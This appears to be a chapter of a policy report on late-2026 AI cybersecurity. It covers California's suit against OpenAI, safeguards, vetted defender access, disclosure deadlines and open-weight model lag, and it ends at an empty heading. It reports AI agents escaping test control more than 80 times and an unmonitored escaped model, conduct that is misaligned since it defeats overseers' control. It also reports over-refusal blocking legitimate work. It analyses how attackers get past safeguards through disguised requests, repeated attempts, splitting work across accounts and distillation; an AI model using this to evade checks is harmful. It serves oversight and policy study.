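On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested under strict control. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the company's own count and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out.

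Bonta brought the case under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both are much older than SB 53. He wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which would matter far less to OpenAI than the court order, though the court might count violations quite differently.

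Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. OpenAI also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. These reports may help the state as well as the company. Constantin reported, for instance, that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in August that the company had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities.

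The two sides disagree about how open OpenAI has been. Bonta issued a subpoena at the end of September, and according to his complaint, the company responded with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court had ruled on any of this when the case began. The suit concerns testing, so even a complete victory for California would not settle what a developer owes the public when it releases a model.

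### The White House accord

The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the document is a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". It carries no penalty for breaking those commitments. The signatories include Meta, which has released open-weight models, but no developer from outside the United States.

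The accord has had at least one visible result. In November OpenAI named four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, that would assess its safety work from inside the company, and linked this to its promise under the accord to accept independent assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four may receive unreleased models, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on the project.

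OpenAI had already planned something similar. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The programme falls short of that, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by Head Topics. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments.

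As ITPro describes them, all four projects examine whether models behave as their developer intends and whether OpenAI would notice if they did not. None tests how easily a criminal could get past Astra's safeguards to misuse it.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own policies may encourage them to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to withhold a model if more than 10% of novices can use it to break into a practice network, and another promises "appropriate" safeguards. Both then release a model with which 20% of novices succeed. California could easily show that the first had broken its promise, but would have to argue with the second about what "appropriate" means. The first company's lawyers would probably advise it to adopt the second's vaguer wording.

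In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI benefited from ambiguity in its own framework. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex* safety report that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for High cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out the safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour and had therefore violated SB 53. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading of its framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI argued that those safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work by itself for long periods. After the Hugging Face break-in, experts again questioned whether the company had these safeguards properly in place, according to Fortune (2026).

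Companies can also keep their stricter promises out of the legally required document. When OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it noted that its *Preparedness Framework* contains practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. If a court read SB 53 as covering only the compliance documents, a company could break its better-known policy without owing the $1 million penalty, although it might still be liable for misleading statements.

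SB 53 did not cause all of the vagueness. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most frameworks before the law took effect. Anthropic rewrote its policy eight weeks after the law took effect, but gave reasons other than the law.

Defenders of these laws can reply that publication lets outsiders see when a company retreats from a commitment. SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version within 30 days and to justify the change. Stelling and colleagues had complained that without such records outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise. The Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that commitments tend not to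 hold when they would interfere with a release. The group is a campaigning organisation, but anyone can check its comparisons against the companies' documents.

This reply is strong when a company abandons a precise promise, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. It is much weaker when the promise was vague from the start, because the company has nothing definite to retreat from. Even a visible retreat may have few consequences, and Anthropic did not restore its pledge after critics noticed.

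The objection therefore applies strongly to SB 53's penalty for developers that break their own frameworks, but less to the law as a whole. The EU's Code makes vague commitments less advantageous by requiring measurable tiers for cyber offence, though developers still choose where to set them. Under California's suit, reassuring public statements could count as deception, whichever document they appear in. That gives companies a reason to say less in public about their safeguards, but a company that had promised nothing could still face the public nuisance claim.

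## Misuse safeguards and vetted access

A developer that puts a highly capable model on general release relies on misuse safeguards to stop attackers from using it. These safeguards also hinder security testers, so OpenAI and Anthropic lift some safeguards for vetted users.

### What happens to a harmful request

Suppose the thief who is after Harrow Freight's customer records opens an account and asks a model to write an exploit for Harrow's tracking site. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests. If the thief gets past this training by disguising the request, a classifier may still block it. When a classifier blocks a request to Anthropic's Fable 5, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The thief then has to get past the earlier model's safeguards, and any help it gives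 will be weaker.

Developers also monitor accounts as a whole. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and it gives its monitoring systems more context on these users. If the thief makes several suspicious requests, Astra may refuse to answer questions it would answer for other customers.

OpenAI also reviews past activity for misuse, so it can ban an account even if nothing blocked the request at the time. This review requires records of what users did, and a ban comes too late if the attacker already has a working exploit.

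### How much gets through

In OpenAI's tests on a set of jailbreaks, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests, down from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI put the set together itself, and no such set can include methods that nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI attributes the figures to training the model to refuse, so its classifiers would presumably stop some of the remaining 8.5%.

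Undisguised requests rarely succeed. In another test, OpenAI asked its models for help with advanced security work, such as building exploits and bypassing logins, and counted how often the models complied. It did not measure whether the resulting attacks worked.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
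| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access level for most defenders, removes the classifiers and other safeguards around the model. Sol still completed only 2% of the requests, so its own refusals stopped nearly all of them in this test. On the jailbreak set, Sol failed to refuse 41%. The two tests used different requests, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Sol often failed to refuse harmful requests once they were disguised.

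Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the ten challenges of CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with several stages. The model had five attempts at each challenge under each access setting, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

| Access | Trials in which safeguards intervened | Successful trials |
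|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The 34 successes show that the model could complete most of these attacks, so the safeguards account for the lack of successes under ordinary access. Even if the 50 trials were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true safeguard failure rate of up to about 6%. Five attempts at the same challenge are not independent, so the true rate could be higher. The benchmark also measures only how well a model attacks and does not test how well a person can disguise an attack from the classifiers.

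Anthropic gave government testers from the American CAISI and the British AISI details of how its safeguards work, a list of known vulnerabilities and live classifier scores. The testers found further weaknesses, and Anthropic reports that long collaboration uncovered more complex ones than a single evaluation could. These results show that people outside the company can find failures its own staff have missed, but not how quickly an attacker without the inside information would break through.

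### Persistence and splitting

An attacker who wants one exploit needs to get only one disguised request past Astra's refusals. If each request has an 8.5% chance of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 51% chance of at least one success in eight attempts (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51) and an 89% chance in 25.

Real attempts to get past safeguards are not independent, because one way of disguising a harmful request may work every time while others never do. An attacker who knows one that works will succeed immediately, but others may never succeed. The average block rate is therefore a poor guide to how any particular attacker will fare. It also changes as people share what works. OpenAI has a rapid-response team on duty around the clock to handle new jailbreaks, and it retests its models against old ones.

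Banning accounts limits the number of attempts. On the same assumptions, if the developer closed the thief's account after three refusals, the thief would have a 23% chance of getting an answer before the ban. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 93%. Bans therefore work much better when new accounts are expensive or require proof of identity.

The thief could also split the work into questions that Harrow's own staff could reasonably ask, spread them over several days, and combine the answers. A classifier that judges each conversation separately may find nothing to block. OpenAI has tried to make Astra's safeguards better at connecting separate conversations, but a thief who uses several accounts, or several companies' models, leaves each developer with only part of the evidence. The thief must still know which parts an attack needs and how they fit together, so safeguards can deny a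 novice most of the uplift and delay a skilled attacker somewhat.

Safeguards have more chances to block a long attack. If the model must carry out 20 steps itself, and each has a 90% chance of getting past the classifiers, the whole attack gets through only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). This may partly explain why Opus 5.5 succeeded so rarely under Defense Access. So classifiers are probably better at stopping a model from running an intrusion than at stopping it from providing one useful piece of code, unless the attacker can use another model for the steps they block.

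### Blocks on legitimate work

In April 2026 a programmer asked Anthropic's coding tool about new configuration options for Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when developers save or share code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the question as a cyber violation, the programmer recounts in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026).

Some errors like this are hard to avoid because malicious requests are rare. Suppose a million requests touch on security and 100 of them come from attackers. A classifier that catches 95 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop about 10,000 legitimate requests, which will make up about 99% of everything it blocks. The developer can make the classifier more lenient, but it will then miss more attackers.

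Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of models like Mythos, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. It said that making the safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards in that week, or it may have accepted many false blocks and reduced their impact by sending the affected requests to Opus 4.8.

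In Astra, false alarms can also come from a monitor that checks for unauthorised actions by the model. If this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. A false alarm is therefore more disruptive for a company running long automated jobs than for someone chatting with the model.

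Safeguards also block approved defenders. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less after security researchers complained about its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic warns members of its programme that they may still run into refusals and blocks on permitted work.

### How a defender gets access

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran Project Glasswing alongside the original Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed safeguards on the company's less capable models for vetted security teams. Anthropic then merged the two into one programme with three tiers. OpenAI had introduced Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in August.

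| Programme and tier | Intended work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations, with up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations, with up to 25 users |
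| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, checking fixes | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing | Individuals and organisations |

Anthropic offers the same models in all three tiers and changes only the safeguards. OpenAI also changes the models. Daybreak Blue customers use general models such as Sol with fewer safeguards, while Daybreak Red customers get models that OpenAI trained for security work.

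Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass data destruction, physical damage and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. Red Team users still face automatic blocks if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. The programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so verified users get no additional help with biology.

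If Harrow's security tester works alone, Anthropic will consider them only for Defense Access. The tester has to describe their work and show a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Defense Access covers checking whether a flaw is real but not developing exploits, and the test results suggest that the safeguards would interrupt most attempts at a complete attack. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals for Daybreak Red, so the tester may have a better chance there.

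A small testing firm can apply for Red Team Access. If it has no industry accreditation or similar proof, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates, public information about its services and recent evidence of its work. Anthropic aims to review these applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed the reviews. The firm then needs separate approval to work for clients such as Harrow. If the firm gets approval as a managed service, Harrow receives a finished report and never uses the model itself.

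Organisations that meet the formal requirements may still be refused access. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists other considerations, including whether somebody could divert the capability and whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, though existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without a new review for the models they already used.

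### Keeping vetted accounts out of the wrong hands

A vetted account is valuable to a thief because safeguards block fewer of its requests. Under Red Team Access, for example, the safeguards did not intervene in any of Anthropic's 50 trials. A thief with such an account could use the model almost as freely as its owner.

Both companies therefore require strong account security. Anthropic makes Defense Access members use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, members must use phishing-resistant authentication and stop using long-lived keys. Red Team members also need background checks and devices that their organisation controls. Organisations attest that they meet these requirements, so Anthropic partly relies on their word. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for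 individual Daybreak accounts since September.

Hardware keys do little to stop a dishonest employee who already has access. Background checks and limits on the number of users reduce that risk, and monitoring may reveal misuse afterwards. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data for monitoring, but it exempts organisations that already had a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. It therefore has less evidence if someone at one of those organisations misuses the programme.

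With fewer safeguards, the model itself may also do something its user didn't authorise. OpenAI strongly encourages but does not require Daybreak customers who use Codex to turn on automatic review, which checks risky actions before the model carries them out.

### What the defenders found

The case for vetted access is that defenders will find and fix flaws before attackers can use them. For example, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). This was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla could fix the flaws quickly because it controls Firefox's code.

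Even so, OpenAI's researchers found 81 serious flaws there months later with GPT-6 Cyber. Some may have been in new code, but if most were old, a thorough search with one model can miss many flaws that defenders or attackers could find with the next.

Researchers have also found many flaws in the Linux kernel. By June, OpenAI's Daybreak work had produced 24 exploits that give an ordinary Linux account higher privileges, according to The Hacker News (2026). GPT-6 Cyber's 948 kernel exploits followed in November, and NDTV reports that OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. OpenAI's own researchers did the November work, so it is better evidence of what skilled people can do with the model than of what Daybreak's customers have achieved.

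Glasswing's totals are much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by October by scanning open-source software. Of the combined total, more than 33,000 were rated critical or high severity.

Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports 33 respondents. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, so Anthropic's estimate is close to the total if non-respondents each found nearly as many flaws as respondents. They may well have found fewer, since organisations with impressive results have more reason to report them.

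Far fewer flaws have a fix. Punto Informatico reports over 9,300 patches, equal to about 7% of the reported flaws, though one patch can fix several. Better figures exist for open-source software, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. By 2 November it looked like this:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
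| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, so most of the findings are probably real. "Confirmed" includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix because they pose little danger. Their severity is less certain. By May, reviewers had confirmed 91% of the candidates that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, but had agreed with that rating for only 62%. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked it to.

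Maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic and the firms reported. That was up from 6% in June, when Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reports. But over the same period, the number of flaws that maintainers knew about but had not fixed rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they lacked capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

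Not every fix is due to Anthropic. The security firm VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public records and found several fixes that seem to predate the reports. The maintainers or other researchers may have found these flaws first, as other researchers did with a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The count of fixes may also be too low, since Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers release without an announcement.

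Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic reported in May that customers had fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Security, a scanning product that then used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, who must first assess a stranger's report. If volunteers' time is the bottleneck, giving defenders a model that is better at finding flaws adds little protection unless it also helps them write and test fixes.

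### Thirty days instead of ninety

Security researchers usually give a software maker time to fix a flaw, typically 90 days, before they publish it. The deadline puts pressure on the maker, and publication lets users protect themselves, but publishing an unfixed flaw also informs attackers. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days if the flaw is critical or high severity and 45 days otherwise.

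According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic justified the shorter deadline by saying that software makers no longer have to work at human speed and that another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. The benefit of a shorter deadline depends on how likely rediscovery is. In a hypothetical case where attackers have a 1% chance of finding a flaw each day, they have a 60% chance of finding it within 90 days but only a 26% chance within 30. If the chance is 1% each month, the figures are about 3% and 1%, so the shorter deadline gains little.

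A shorter deadline protects users only if it leads to faster fixes. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, well within 30 days, but by then they had fixed only 75 of the 530 it had reported. The average probably reflects the easier cases, because it excludes flaws that were still unfixed. If most maintainers can't keep up, a 30-day deadline could give attackers details of flaws they can still exploit.

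Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets maintainers who are making progress ask for a 14-day extension. Anthropic aims to agree on a manageable pace before it sends a project many reports. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic plans to involve an outside coordinator and still publish at the deadline.

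Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, is also shortening its disclosure deadline, but more slowly. The deadline will fall from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The slower schedule gives software makers another year to prepare, but if Anthropic is right about rediscovery, it also gives attackers longer to find the same flaws.

Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. This may not be enough protection, because an attacker can find the flaw by studying what the fix changed. The Decoder describes an Anthropic study in which Mythos Preview worked from security patches and completed eight attack chains before Microsoft's automatic update service would have updated a single device. The service takes seven days to get a patch to 90% of registered devices. Harrow, which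 installs fixes late, would be exposed for much longer.

### Whether access favours large firms

Most of Glasswing's launch partners were large technology companies. Anthropic's reason for choosing them is sound, though incomplete. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, including firms outside Glasswing.

Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that the benefits will spread so easily. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, she says that many providers of critical infrastructure find it very difficult to fix flaws, and that how much organisations with fewer resources will gain is an open question. She also asks whether AI companies should decide who takes part in partnerships that governments have traditionally helped to run. Access also affects competition, because a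 security company that can use a restricted model can offer customers something that rivals without access can't.

Anthropic has since widened the programme. In May it lifted a requirement that partners keep their findings inside the programme, allowing them to share these with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, according to Quartz (2026). In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including water, power and healthcare providers. These were still mostly organisations with a very wide reach. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

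Smaller defenders gained more from the later changes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security and a way for business customers to scan their code with Mythos 5. From October, independent researchers and volunteer maintainers could apply for Defense Access. OpenAI let companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike use its cyber models in products and services for their own customers, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. A firm with no security experts can now get some of the models' benefit by buying those products and services.

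These changes address much of the complaint about who may use the models, but less of Ji's concern over resources. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, and even they will have to test and install the resulting fixes. Harrow could hire a testing firm with Red Team Access to find its weaknesses, but it would still need someone to fix them.

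## Open-weight models as a substitute

A thief who can't get past the safeguards on Fable 5 or Astra may download an open-weight model and use it against Harrow instead. How much help the thief loses by switching depends largely on the open-weight lag, the time open-weight models take to match a closed model's ability.

### Measuring the lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from July 2026, contains the most detailed measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for older closed models with similar results. It measured the lag as the time between the two models' release dates.

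AISI first used 70 of its short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. Only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so the comparison provides the least evidence about the most dangerous skills. But the matches stayed the same when AISI used all 96 of its tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each.

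On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates how far V4-Pro trails on long attacks. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so they may be slightly better than they appeared.

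AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 465* that the change means the gap between models a company can control and models nobody controls is shrinking. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has an interest in that argument. He also thinks open-weight models can look strong on narrow tests while lacking some of the general ability of closed ones, which would explain why GLM-5.2 did worse on the network.

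American government testers also found a lag of four months. In CAISI's (2026) tests, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, but its overall ability was closer to that of a model from December 2025.

Open-weight models then improved quickly. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It reached step 17 of the simulated network on average, versus 11 for GLM-5.2, and took over the whole network in one of ten runs. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The score gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, running code of its own choice. The best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

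### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would match it between early August and early November. AISI warned against that extrapolation because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps that open-weight developers might not repeat within that time.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and Anthropic later tested it. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. If the models were equally good and the attempts independent, a gap of at least six would arise by chance more than half the time. On an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 tasks,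 while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never done so.

Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that let a malicious web page read files on the visitor's computer. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned public information about two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and it cost $20.40. An attacker could use the same method against any firm that hasn't installed the fix.

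Epoch AI's index of cyber ability gives a less dramatic picture. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model, but only level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Measured from August, that means January or February, before the announcement of Mythos Preview.

Both results can be right, because Epoch AI's index combines several benchmarks, whereas ExploitBench tests one skill on one piece of software. The V8 flaws are also public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included information about some of them, as OpenAI suspected of Astra's. GLM-5.3 has probably come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits for V8, but the evidence doesn't show that it has caught up overall.

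A later test of whole attacks also found a small gap. *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Mediafax article citing Wired, reports that Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, had models break into two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, met about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to use one company's network to reach another's. OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives there, and DeepSeek's met 21. The reported comparison did not include Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek has matched that model.

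| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None (below Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, overall cyber ability | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
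| Anthropic, ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The best of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Meanwhile, the best closed models have improved. AISI built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with modern defences and no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, one important Windows defence was off, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. If open-weight models trail Astra by four to seven months, they will be able to do this between January and April 2027, though AISI's warning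 about extrapolation applies here too.

For Harrow, whether an open-weight model is good enough matters more than how far it trails the best closed model. A thief does not need Astra to break into a firm that is slow to install fixes. Kimi K3 succeeded in one in ten attempts on a weakly defended network, which suggests that by July open-weight models were becoming good enough for such targets, if the thief already had a way in.

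### Claims that small models find the same flaws

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some security specialists argued that open-weight models could already do the same work. AISLE, a company that sells AI-based flaw detection, gave small, cheap open-weight models the relevant code for the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that the models "recovered much of the same analysis". He concludes that the advantage lies in the system that security experts build around a model, rather than in the model itself. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports the test along with another study that reached a similar conclusion.

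AISLE told the models which parts of the code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for, and gave them further hints, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Mythos Preview had to find the flaws in whole programs. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's task to telling a needle from a single straw. The commenter counted 18 correct detections out of 18, but also 12 false alarms in 18 cases.

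A false alarm rate of two in three makes such a model almost useless on its own for searching a large program. Suppose the model checks a program in 10,000 pieces, ten of which contain a flaw. It would flag all ten and about 6,660 of the others, so only one warning in 667 would be real. A model that can write a working exploit can check its own findings, which is one reason exploit development matters so much.

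AISLE's argument has some merit, because an attacker can also build a system that divides up the code, supplies hints and checks the answers. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, found that adding such a system changed its results more than switching models did. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a LessWrong post, replies to AISLE that even leading models missed the flaws in a Semgrep experiment without hints. It adds that AISLE's follow-up rediscovered a simpler flaw in the FreeBSD operating system but not the more complex one in OpenBSD. Fort, AISLE's founder, answers in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* with the company's public record of discoveries. That record is good evidence that AISLE's whole system finds real flaws, but it doesn't show that an attacker without AISLE's expertise could find them with a small model.

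Semgrep's benchmark separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It tests for a common fault in which a website fails to check whether a user may see a record. On Harrow's site, for example, a customer might see another customer's delivery by changing the parcel number in the web address. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, and the best Claude model tested scored 37%. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 for each flaw it found. But Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos Preview at turning flaws into working exploits. That was true of the models available in early summer, but GLM-5.3 made it out of date within weeks.

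### Distillation

One way to catch up quickly is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many thousands of requests and trains its own model to produce similar responses. This costs much less than developing the same skills independently, but it requires access to the stronger model.

Researchers at Graphistry, a data-analysis company, suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. The suggestion remains unproven, and similar performance is weak evidence of copying because developers who train on similar data with similar methods may get similar models.

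If distillation helps open-weight models catch up, misuse safeguards may also lengthen their lag, because developers who distill from a model that refuses to write exploits get no exploits to train on. This could explain why GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did relatively well at finding flaws or on short tasks but poorly at the last stages of exploitation. The Decoder likewise suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind.

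But GLM-5.3 is difficult to explain this way. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from post-training, in which developers teach the base model how to behave and solve tasks. The gains were largest in the later stages of exploitation, where closed models' safeguards are supposed to block the answers. Z.ai may have got such answers by defeating those safeguards, but it could also have trained the model on exploit tasks by rewarding it for success. If it did the latter, restricting access to closed models will do little to slow its next model.

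### What open-weight developers do before release

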